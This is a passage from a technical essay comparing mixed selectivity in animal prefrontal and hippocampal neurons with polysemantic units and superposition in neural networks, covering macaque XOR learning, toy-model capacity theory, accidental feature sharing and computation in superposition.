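If mixing helps an animal find a rule but makes it harder to extend one, mixing should decline as the animal learns. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two macaques new to the task. On each trial, a monkey saw a blue or green circle and then a square or a diamond. Under an XOR rule, blue followed by a square or green followed by a diamond led to a reward, and the other two pairs did not. The shapes could also be narrow or broad, but their width never affected the reward.

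The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, and looking away early ended the trial. As training went on, they increasingly did this more on trials that would have brought no reward than on trials that would have, which showed what they had learned.

The researchers recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, starting with the first session, and divided the sessions into four learning stages. Between the first stage and the last, linear readouts became worse at detecting colour, shape and width, but their accuracy for the XOR did not change significantly. Dimensionality fell according to two measures. Mean accuracy over all 35 groupings of the eight stimuli dropped, and the axis that captured the most variation in average responses accounted for 58% of it, up from 47%.

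Wójcik and colleagues then measured each neuron's sensitivity to colour, to shape and to the XOR. In the first stage, these sensitivities were distributed across neurons almost as if assigned at random. By the fourth stage, the population had moved towards a "minimal" pattern, in which neurons respond only to the XOR. The researchers moved the electrodes to new cells before every session, so the study shows how the population changed but not how any single cell did.

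These late neurons still mix, since a cell that signals the XOR combines colour and shape nonlinearly. It counts as pure only if the variable is "this pair brings a reward". But the variety of mixtures across the population declined.

The decline may save energy. Wójcik and colleagues show mathematically that the minimal pattern gives the best performance for the least total firing. Artificial networks trained with a penalty on activity converged on this pattern, while networks trained without the penalty kept their random mixtures. However, the networks received the XOR as a ready-made input, so the result explains why a population might stop encoding colour and shape once it has the XOR, but not how it computes the XOR.

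Because the XOR predicted a reward, the late activity might have reflected only the monkeys' anticipation of juice. To check this, the researchers reanalysed older recordings from four monkeys that learned to report whether two shapes matched. Correct answers brought a reward whether or not the shapes matched, and the neural population's activity still moved towards the minimal pattern.

Their second experiment dealt with the same objection and tested transfer directly. It added pink and khaki circles, which followed the same rule as blue and green, and mixed old and new colours at random. Each colour now indicated which shape would bring a reward, so an old colour and a new one could indicate the same shape. Since the shape had not yet appeared, activity during the colour period could not reflect whether a reward was coming.

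The team recorded 356 neurons, again in four stages. At first, many cells mainly distinguished the new colours from the old, which the researchers interpret as an effect of novelty. In the second stage the population's responses resembled random mixing, and in the third and fourth they shifted towards signalling only the colour's meaning in individual cells. Readouts became less accurate at identifying which set a colour belonged to but stayed as accurate at identifying its meaning.

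Transfer improved over the same period. Across neurons, the correlation between sensitivity to meaning in the old colours and in the new ones rose from −0.15 (not significantly different from zero) to 0.37. A readout trained to decode meaning in one set got better at decoding it in the other, until it did about as well as on the set it was trained on. The XOR signal generalised between the sets from the first stage. The monkeys also learned the new colours faster than the original ones, judging by how they cut trials short in the first three sessions.

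This seems to conflict with Rigotti and colleagues' finding that dimensionality fell before monkeys made mistakes. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Their monkeys faced one complete task from the first day and practised it for five weeks. In many other studies, monkeys learn a task in parts or switch between tasks, so they may soon need information again that is irrelevant now.

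Recordings from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in attention and eye movements, offer some support. In *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025) recorded from two trained macaques as they performed three tasks in the same session. Part of the activity encoded task and stimulus location separately, and part combined the two nonlinearly. But the study did not compare early with late training, so the mixing may not have depended on the number of tasks.

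Specialisation could also make a population slower to learn something new. If reward had come to depend on colour alone, a readout of Wójcik and colleagues' late-stage neurons would have had less colour information to use. Both of their experiments kept the same rule, so they do not show whether the monkeys would have been slower to learn a new one.

### How often each cell should respond

A brain can also adjust the trade-off by changing how selective its mixed cells are. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization–discrimination trade-off*, modelled cells that receive random combinations of inputs and varied the fraction of input patterns to which each cell responds. A cell with a high threshold fires only when many of its inputs coincide, so it separates similar situations well, but a little noise can stop it from firing.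 A cell that responds to half of all patterns is less affected by noise and responds the same way to more of them. The best fraction depended on the task, but it was close to one in ten in all the realistic cases they analysed.

In that paper, "generalisation" means responding consistently to noisy versions of the same situation. Transfer to a new combination of variables is harder, so a cell that responds to a tenth of all patterns may still fail the test with red and blue shapes.

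Fruit flies face the same choice when they learn smells. Their mushroom body has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, and a small share of them respond to any one odour. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* explains why the share is not smaller. If each odour activated a single cell, the fly could represent no more than 2,000 odours and would miss one whenever its cell failed to fire. Overlap between the groups of cells that respond to different odours also helps the fly apply what it has learned about one odour to similar chemical mixtures.

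Noise is another reason to avoid complex mixtures. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, Enel, Procyk and colleagues (2016) added increasing noise to the inputs of a prefrontal cortex model. Units that encoded more complex mixtures lost them at lower noise levels, and the model's performance fell along with the number of mixed units. This noise enters before the mixing, so the protection that Johnston and colleagues described may not apply. Enel and colleagues also point out that random connections need many more neurons than necessary to cover complex combinations, although learning can reduce the excess.

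### Recovering the separate objects

Some mixing makes the original stimuli harder to recover. When two objects are in view, a visual neuron's response is often close to a weighted average of its responses to each object alone. Orhan and Ma (2015), in *Neural population coding of multiple stimuli*, calculated how precisely a decoder could identify the individual objects from such responses. Some common forms of mixing reduced precision more than a large drop in firing rates or a large increase in noise did, and the loss grew with the number of objects.

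A simplified case shows how this happens. Let x and y be the values of some property, such as brightness, for two objects. One group of cells carries wx + (1 − w)y and another carries (1 − w)x + wy, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. When w is above one half, solving for x gives an estimate with a standard error of σ√(w² + (1 − w)²) / (2w − 1). With no mixing (w = 1), the error is σ. It grows to about 1.6σ at w = 0.75 and 3.6σ at w = 0.6. At w = 0.5, both groups carry the average of x and y, so no decoder can recover the two values separately.

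The result depends on the mixing rule and on the assumption that the brain needs to recover the separate objects. Orhan and Ma found that mixing does less harm when neurons differ in how they weight the objects or when their noise is correlated in a particular way, and they derived conditions under which it does no harm. Their result does not contradict that of Johnston and colleagues, because averaging the responses to two objects brings different scenes closer together, whereas the codes Johnston and colleagues studied move stimuli further apart.

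### Cells that specialise

If mixing has these costs, we might expect some cells to avoid it. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats that made perceptual judgements for rewards. A clustering analysis sorted the neurons into distinct groups, and each group's responses matched one quantity in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that frontal cells mix variables at random.

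Monkeys have specialised cells too. Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, showed two monkeys pairs of displays, each with 1, 3 or 9 dots. The monkeys had to judge whether the numbers matched before learning which movement would report their answer. Of the 117 prefrontal neurons that encoded the decision, 68 encoded none of the other variables tested. Among cells that encoded the first or the second number, only about a third encoded nothing else. The population's decision signal was the same whatever the numbers were, which makes it suitable for new pairs of numbers. But "same or different" is a nonlinear function of two numbers, so the specialised decision cells are pure in the same sense as Wójcik and colleagues' late-stage neurons.

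The best-known specialists are concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found them in 2005 in patients with electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Another responded to various photographs of Jennifer Aniston, but not to those showing her with Brad Pitt. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe* (Rey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which patients were told two different stories about the same person or place. Nearly all the cells that responded to that person or place did so equally in both stories. A memory system could use such cells to recognise someone in any setting without learning each setting separately.

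Defenders of mixed selectivity reply that these cells may only look pure. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* treats the Jennifer Aniston neuron as a rare extreme on a continuous spectrum, and warns that some apparently selective cells may be mixed cells that researchers have not tested enough. This concern applies especially to concept cells. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and objects, and each concept cell responds to 50 of them. If researchers show the patient images of 100 of the 10,000, chosen at random, about three-quarters of the cells that respond at all will respond to exactly one image and look perfectly specialised.

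The evidence from the stories would hold even if testing more images showed that the cells respond to several people, because a cell can do that and still ignore the setting in which each person appears. Transfer also does not require cells that specialise in a single variable. In Bernardi and colleagues' recordings, such cells were rare, and the variables that generalised did not depend especially on them.

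The amount of specialisation also varies across the cortex. Posani and colleagues found no distinct classes of neurons outside primary sensory areas, but Hirokawa and colleagues did find them in the frontal cortex of rats. The studies used different tasks and different tests for clusters, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Kira and colleagues found that cells signalling the XOR in their maze were spread across the back of the mouse cortex in a gradient. Studies covered by the *New insights* review found more nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal than in the parietal cortex of monkeys, and less mixing for some variables, such as reward, than for others.

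A population can also specialise in one respect and mix in another. The same review describes recordings from the parietal cortex of a tetraplegic patient who imagined or attempted movements of the hand or shoulder on either side of the body. Separate groups of cells represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, the cells randomly mixed information about the side of the body and whether the movement was imagined or attempted.

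Researchers have found concept cells in the hippocampus, but neurons there give mixed responses in other tasks. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded hippocampal neurons while people used a joystick to chase prey in a video game. The neurons responded to mixtures of the player's position, the positions of prey and predators, and the direction of gaze, in an arrangement that still allowed generalisation between position and gaze.

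## Why do AI models develop polysemantic units?

AI models develop polysemantic units for several reasons, only some of which benefit the model. When a layer has fewer dimensions than there are useful features, it can store more of them if features share units. Spreading each feature over several units also protects it from noise added during training. But features can also end up on the same unit by accident, or because the layer's axes have no special meaning, and neither of these benefits the model. Researchers have demonstrated these causes mostly in toy models, which are networks small enough to analyse in full.

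### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

The usual explanation is a shortage of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues tested it with a network that receives a list x of n feature strengths, squeezes it into a layer with only m dimensions, and tries to rebuild the list:

- squeezed layer: h = Wx
- rebuilt list: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ projects h onto each feature's direction to give a reading for that feature, and b adds a constant to each reading. Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1.

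With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on how rare they were. When every feature was always present, the two most important features each had their own dimension and the other three were not represented. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

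Shi and colleagues show why the rarity of features matters, using an example in which two features share one dimension. The first feature has direction +1 and the second −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, unless both features are present, when they cancel and both read as zero. If each feature is independently present at strength 1 with probability p, both are present on a fraction p² of inputs. The squared error on those inputs is 2, so the average error is 2p². Storing only f₁ and always outputting zero for f₂ gives an average error of p, so sharing the dimension is better when p is below 1/2.

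If two features, f₁ and f₂, each appear on 1% of inputs, having them share a unit gives an expected squared error of 0.0002, while dropping one gives 0.01, fifty times as much. Sharing causes an error only when both features appear together, whereas dropping a feature causes an error every time it appears. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p, the probability that each feature appears, is below one half. If the network outputs the dropped feature's average instead of zero, the error from dropping falls to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below one third. Sharing depends on the ReLU, which sets negative readings to zero. Without it, the reading of f₂ would be −1 whenever f₁ appeared alone.

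Wide layers have far more room than this example suggests, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The small overlaps between these directions still produce false readings. A negative b can push the false readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them, but it also shrinks the true readings.

### Which features get their own dimension?

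Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget that training divides among features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², summed over all features j, including i itself.

Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. It is 1 for a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others and 0 for a feature the model drops. Two features pointing in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. Three features at 120 degrees in a plane have 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 each, for a total of 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. The total capacity of all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

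The loss is lowest when moving capacity from one feature to another would not reduce it further. At that point, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount once it had one. The network drops a feature if even its first increment of capacity would reduce the loss by less. Sharing also requires diminishing returns, because if each increment reduced the loss by more than the last, the best division would give each feature either a full dimension or none.

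Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem exactly for a network that squares its activations. The solution depends on each feature's importance v and on its kurtosis k, the average fourth power of the feature after scaling it to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Kurtosis is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. For example, a feature that takes the values +a and −a equally often on a fraction p of inputs, and is otherwise zero, has k = 1/p. With a threshold λ that depends on the number of dimensions available, features with

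- v above λ get their own dimension
- v between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ share
- v below 2λ/(k − 1) are dropped.

If k is 3 or less, no feature shares. Within the sharing band, capacity is [(k − 1)v/λ − 2] / (k − 3). Suppose five features compete for three dimensions and each is present on one input in eleven, so that k = 11. For the importances below, λ comes out at 1:

| Importance | Capacity |
|---|---|
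| 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

The band widens as features become rarer. For features present on 1% of inputs, it runs from about a fiftieth of the threshold to the threshold.

The solution assumes that features are independent and have equal kurtosis. It also describes the best arrangement, which training may not find. However, Scherlis and colleagues saw the same pattern in small networks with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes in their own model, with sharp transitions between them.

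When features outnumber units, some units have to respond to several features. This kind of polysemanticity is useful because a network forced to give each feature its own unit would lose the less important ones. A feature's importance here is how much it helps reduce the training loss. A feature that matters a great deal to a safety monitor but seldom helps the model predict could therefore be among those that share a unit or are not represented at all.

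### Interference and the size of the model

If models are short of dimensions, wider models should have less interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this idea to explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow.

They trained a version of the toy model in which some features are more common than others. When the network stored only the most common features, without overlap, its loss came from the features it had dropped, and the benefit of extra width depended on how common those were. When it stored all the features in overlapping directions, the loss was usually close to proportional to 1/m, where m is the width. This is because the squared components of a direction of length one add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the average squared interference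 between features. At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured overlaps in the output head, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word). The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses on several datasets and found that, excluding a part that does not depend on model size, the loss fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04.

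They connected these measurements to the toy model by assuming that each token is one feature, and they did not measure the features of the intermediate layers. The overlaps in the output head are also less informative than they look, because more than 50,000 token directions can't all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions, and random directions would give the same 1/m.

The evidence therefore rests mainly on the loss. But an earlier theory also predicts that loss falls as 1/m, because many parameters perform the same task and their independent noise averages out. Liu and colleagues think that theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. The wider models in these families were also deeper, and their explanation assumes that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. The result makes it plausible that superposition helps real language models,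 but it is weak evidence about polysemantic units, because the output head takes as input a vector whose individual axes have no special role.

### Features that keep company

In the examples so far, interference only did harm, because the features were independent. But in real text, some words tend to appear together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder like Elhage and colleagues' to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. They found that overlap between the representations of related words helped the network do this.

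A model can store two words that always appear together on a single dimension, each with weight 1/√2. When both are present, each word contributes one half to its own reading and one half to the other's, so both readings are exactly 1 without a ReLU. If one word appears alone, both readings are 0.5.

In the trained networks, "December" contributed in this way to the reading of "Christmas". The months formed a circle in calendar order, as researchers had already observed in language models. Related words clustered when the layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Storing d features separately and removing interference with a ReLU requires squared weights that add up to about d, while exploiting the correlations can reduce the total to m.

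In Liu and colleagues' toy model, by contrast, weight decay reduced the number of features stored. The model's features were independent, so it had no correlations to exploit. Developers therefore can't assume that weight decay will reduce sharing between features.

This form of sharing is useful as long as the correlations hold. A network that associates Christmas with December may represent Christmas more weakly in a text about July, so a monitor that uses the Christmas feature is partly measuring whether the usual context is present.

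Correlation explains units that mix related things better than it explains a unit that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. Elhage and colleagues found that features which never occur together tend to take opposite directions, because that arrangement causes no errors. This may be a likelier source of strange pairings like lipstick and wild boars, which seldom appear in the same picture.

### Sharing by chance

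Features can also end up on the same unit even when there are plenty of units for all of them. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, explains the mechanism with another autoencoder. This autoencoder is trained with a penalty on hidden-layer activations, which encourages it to represent each feature with a single unit.

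Every feature begins with a small random weight on every unit. Training enlarges these weights in proportion to their size, while a penalty on the weights shrinks them all by the same amount. Each feature's largest weight therefore outgrows the others, which fall to zero. The unit that started with the largest weight for dogs ends up representing dogs, and if it also started with the largest weight for airplanes, it ends up representing both.

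With m units, the chance that two given features have the same strongest unit is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, so the expected number of pairs that share a strongest unit is n(n − 1)/(2m). For 100 features and 1,000 units, that is 4,950/1,000, or about five pairs, even though the network has ten times as many units as features.

Only about half of these collisions last. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and training removes one or both from the unit. If the signs are opposite, the false reading is negative and the ReLU removes it, so training doesn't separate the features. The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore about n²/(4m), or 2.5 in the example. The researchers tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic units in a model with 256 units and 4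 in a model with 4,096, and the experimental results matched it fairly well.

This polysemanticity doesn't help the network, which could rebuild its inputs equally well with one unit per feature. It was harmless during training only because each training input contained a single feature. If dogs and airplanes appeared together, their signals would cancel. A reader of the preliminary report predicted that accidental sharing would become much rarer, and perhaps vanish, if features sometimes occurred together in training. The researchers agreed that the result depends on features not occurring together, but argued that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely do.

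They also acknowledge that modern networks seldom use this penalty, but they found that noise in the units can cause accidental sharing too. If such sharing is common, preventing it by widening the network would take a very large number of units. With 10,000 features, the formula still gives an average of one polysemantic unit in a network of 25 million units. The researchers suggest a remedy that would add far fewer units, though they had not tested it. A developer would duplicate a polysemantic unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

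### Protection against noise

Some training methods add noise on purpose. Dropout, for example, switches off a random fraction of units at each step. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) compares this to sending a message over an unreliable line. Without redundancy in how a network stores information, a dropout rate D over N layers leaves a fraction (1 − D)ᴺ of its capacity, which is 35% for a rate of 10% and ten layers. A network that stores information redundantly can correct errors at every layer and keep about 1 − D, or 90%.

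Mixing features can provide redundancy with fewer units than keeping separate copies of each feature. Suppose one unit carries "French", another carries "mentions a dog", and a third carries their sum. If any one unit fails, the other two are enough to recover both features, provided that later layers can identify which unit failed. Keeping two separate copies of each feature would take four units. The third unit is polysemantic and useful, even though the layer has more units than features.

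Noise can therefore make units more polysemantic while reducing the number of features a layer stores. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout lowered the estimated number of features by up to half in small networks that had to tell whether groups of bits contained an odd number of ones. Narrow networks were the most sensitive to dropout. The paper suggests that spreading each feature over several units leaves less room for others. If so, the number of polysemantic units is a poor measure of how many features a layer stores.

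Marshall and Kirchner also looked for redundancy in a language model. They measured how steeply the variation in its activations declines from the axis with the most variation to the axis with the least. A steep decline is a sign of redundancy, but the decline was shallow throughout the model. This suggests that protection against noise was not the main influence on the model's representations, though the measure is indirect.

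### Axes without a meaning

Polysemantic units in the residual stream need no special explanation. As in the earlier rotation example, the mixing neither helps nor harms the model.

In a layer with a privileged basis, features have a reason to line up with individual units, so if units there are polysemantic, there must be another cause, such as a shortage of dimensions, chance or noise. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* warns that many researchers and grantmakers treat superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. This could lead them to look for a shortage of dimensions where there is none.

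### Why nobody knows the mix of causes

No one has measured what share of the polysemantic units in a trained language model is due to each cause, and the obvious experiments would not determine it. Widening a model should relieve a shortage of dimensions, but only once there are about as many dimensions as features. Elhage and colleagues found that when features greatly outnumber dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features stored, so the layer stays as crowded as before. Accidental sharing also persists in wide layers. If a wider model were still polysemantic, either cause could therefore explain it.

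Another approach would be to train the same model several times from different random weights and compare which features share units. If features share units because the layer has too few dimensions, some groupings should recur, since correlations in the data influence which features share. If the sharing is accidental, the groupings should differ each time. But differing groupings would not prove that it is accidental, as a crowded layer may have many equally good arrangements.

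A more basic problem is that researchers have to estimate a language model's features, whereas they know a toy model's true features because they chose them. Errors in the estimates can look like polysemanticity, and so can words with several meanings, which *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* studies.

Lecomte and colleagues call instead for measuring how much performance a network loses as its units become less polysemantic. That would not identify the causes of polysemanticity, but it would show how much of it developers could remove for a given loss in performance.

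## Do polysemantic units in AI models compute, or only store?

Polysemantic units can compute as well as store. In hand-designed networks, they compute many more functions than there are units, and a few small trained networks do something similar. But training produces this kind of computation only under some conditions, and there is little research on whether language models rely on it.

The neuroscientists' case for mixing may not fully apply to AI, depending on whether polysemantic units compute or only store features. They value mixing largely because a cell that combines variables lets a linear readout perform tasks it otherwise could not. If the shared units in an AI model only store features, developers can't cite that benefit as a reason to leave them mixed.

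### Packing and spreading

Superposition saves units by packing many rare features into fewer dimensions, but this causes interference. Nonlinear mixed selectivity instead uses extra units to spread a few variables over more dimensions than they need, which lets a linear readout label the inputs in more ways.

Researchers sometimes treat mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as the same thing. He and colleagues list them as a single issue shared by neuroscience and AI interpretability, and Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues take mixed selectivity in deep networks as support for the superposition hypothesis. This evidence is weak, because rotating the feature directions also produces mixed responses, even without superposition.

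A unit can still take part in packing, in computing a new combination, or in both. For example, suppose a layer has two units. Each unit adds up some inputs that are 0 or 1, in some cases subtracts 1, and then applies a ReLU. The table shows three ways to wire this layer.

| What the layer does | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Features a readout can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores | ReLU(x + z) | ReLU(y + z) | x, y, z |
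| Computes | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(c + d − 1) | "a and b", "c and d" |
| Does both | ReLU(a + b + e + f − 1) | ReLU(c + d + e + f − 1) | "a and b", "c and d", "e and f" |

In the storing layer, x alone gives the activations (1, 0), y alone gives (0, 1) and z alone gives (1, 1), so two units store three features. This works only if the features occur one at a time, because x and y together also give (1, 1). The ReLU changes nothing here because there are no negative values to remove, so the mixing is linear.

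The ReLU matters in the computing layer because a + b − 1 is positive only when both inputs are 1. Unit 1 computes the same product as the extra neuron that made XOR readable in the mouse example. The layer has no superposition, because the two new features occupy two units.

The last layer computes three combinations with two units. When all active inputs belong to the same pair, "a and b" gives (1, 0), "c and d" gives (0, 1), "e and f" gives (1, 1), and a single input gives (0, 0). Interference returns when inputs from different pairs are active together. For example, a and e together also give (1, 0), which would be misread as "a and b".

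Unit 1 responds to two unrelated things in the storing layer (x and z) and two in the last layer ("a and b" and "e and f"). Polysemanticity therefore doesn't show whether a unit computes anything.

### One unit, thousands of pairs

The last layer is a small version of a much larger construction. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that receives m yes-or-no inputs and must make the AND of every pair readable. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious design gives each pair its own unit.

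Hänni and colleagues instead connect each unit to a random set of inputs, with weights of 1, and subtract 1 from the total, so the unit fires when at least two of its inputs are active. A readout tests whether a particular pair of inputs is active by averaging all the units connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 units and each input connects to a random tenth of them. On average, any two inputs then have 100 units in common, any three have 10, and any four have 1. The average over the 100 units that A and B share comes out as follows:

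| Active inputs | Average reading for "A and B" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1.1 |
| A and C | 0.1 |
| C and D | 0.01 |

When A and C are active, only the 10 units that also connect to C fire, and the other 90 bring the average down. Some overlaps are larger than average by chance, but a threshold of one half leaves a wide margin when only two inputs are active. The margin shrinks as more inputs become active. If A is active with five inputs other than B, the reading is about 0.5.

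Each unit in this example is highly polysemantic. It connects to about 100 inputs and helps compute all of the roughly 4,950 pairs they form. The design resembles the neuroscientists' picture of a large, varied population of mixed cells from which a readout can select the relevant signals.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights also makes every pairwise AND readable. The readout adds the outputs of units in which A and B have weights of the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those in which the signs differ. If only A is active, the two groups respond equally on average and cancel. If both are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the first group responds more strongly. A readable combination is therefore no evidence that training produced it, let alone that later layers use it.

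### How wide must the layer be?

For a fixed number of active inputs, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of order (log m)⁸/ε², where m is the total number of inputs, is enough to keep every reading within ε of the correct value. This width grows very slowly with m, but it is large even when m is modest. Shi and colleagues calculate that, using log₂, the formula gives about 25 billion units for a million inputs, even before the division by ε². For 1,000 inputs, the same calculation gives 97 million units, nearly 200 times as many as one unit per pair of inputs.

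The earlier example worked with 10,000 units because it allowed only two active inputs and tolerated large errors. The formula also leaves out constant factors. So we can infer little from the theorem about what a layer of realistic size can or cannot compute.

That bound assumes each input reaches the layer separately. If the inputs are already in superposition, the layer needs a width of order √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Errors also accumulate when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by alternating computing layers with layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1. They argue that a network of width d can imitate a logic circuit of width about d to the power 1.5, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so a network of width 10,000 could imitate a circuit about a million gates wide.

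### Computing takes more room than storing

If few of m features are active at once, a layer needs a width of only about log m to store which ones are active. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing features takes far more width. In the paper's main task, a network must produce an ordered list of m′ outputs, each the AND of a specified pair of inputs. The same architecture must be able to produce any such list with the right parameters.

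The proof is a counting argument. If an architecture can carry out N different tasks, its parameters must be able to take at least N different settings, which requires at least log₂N bits. A million outputs can be arranged in 1,000,000! orders, and treating each order as a different task requires about 18.5 million bits. A layer in which n units feed n others has n² weights, so at 8 bits per weight, n must be at least about 1,520. In general, for m′ outputs, the width must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′).

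Adler and Shavit also construct a network that does the task with a width of order √m′ log m′, so the bound is nearly tight. The bound means that a layer of n units can compute at most about n²/log n features, far fewer than it can store.

The bound on width assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter. It holds even if only two inputs are ever active and the network may get some fraction (less than half) of the relevant inputs wrong. With v active inputs, the width of the matching construction grows by a factor of order v · 2ᵛ · log m. For ten active inputs, v · 2ᵛ is 10,240.

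The most important condition on Adler and Shavit's bound is that one architecture has to cover the whole family of tasks. A network built for a single function may be much narrower. Hänni and colleagues' layer can have fewer units than the bound seems to permit because it always computes all the pairs and leaves the choice of pair to a readout whose weights do not count towards the width.

The counting argument is general enough to suggest a limit for language models too, even though they are not lists of ANDs. The number of features a model can compute probably depends on how many parameters it has, and may be far below the number its layers could store.

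### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never reach them. In an early experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a narrow layer to output the absolute value of each of many rare features. Separate circuits would need two units per feature, because the absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but training reached a solution that shared units among features. In one arrangement, a feature wrongly excited an unrelated output through a shared unit, another unit inhibited that output, and the final ReLU removed the negative remainder.

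Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on Hänni and colleagues' task, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 units for the 4,950 pairs of inputs. The networks solved the task, but every unit had a substantial weight on every input and contributed to every output, whereas the theory uses sparse wiring. The weights took only two values, typically in the ratio of 0.1 to −0.25, and about three-quarters of them were positive.

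For any pair of inputs A and B, the units then fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. With a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU, and ignoring the other inputs, the groups respond like this:

| A, B | Both weights positive | Only A's positive | Only B's positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
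| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two groups, subtracting the inner two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other inputs add noise to each unit, but the readout reduces it by averaging over many units in each group.

The networks kept sharing units even when they had as many units as pairs, so a shortage of units can't be the only reason. Newgas's explanation is that many noisy calculations can average out to a better answer than a few cleaner ones, and that weight decay favours many small weights over a few large ones. The advantage depends on sparsity. Once about ten inputs were active, training began to produce much cruder solutions, such as adding A and B and scaling the sum.

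Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and found a similar pattern of readouts. The two-valued weights lowered the loss by only a constant factor. This agrees with Hänni and colleagues' theorem about random layers and means that training only needed to refine a capacity that was already present.

The best design may depend on the task. Adler and Shavit's construction gives each AND its own random set of units and routes both inputs to that set. It suits tasks where each input affects only a few outputs, whereas every input in Newgas's task affected 99. Adler and Shavit report that a later study with Dan Alistarh found this routing in small networks after ordinary training.

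### The dispute over compressed computation

The best-documented test of whether training finds shared computation began with a result that was initially misinterpreted. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 rarely active inputs, using a layer of only 50 units. A residual connection carried the inputs past this layer, so the units had to compute only the ReLUs.

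One unit can compute one ReLU perfectly, so a network that didn't share units between inputs could handle 50 inputs exactly and ignore the other 50. Active inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so each ignored input causes an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active. Because only half the inputs are ignored, the average across all of them is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better than this baseline. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than computation in superposition, because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

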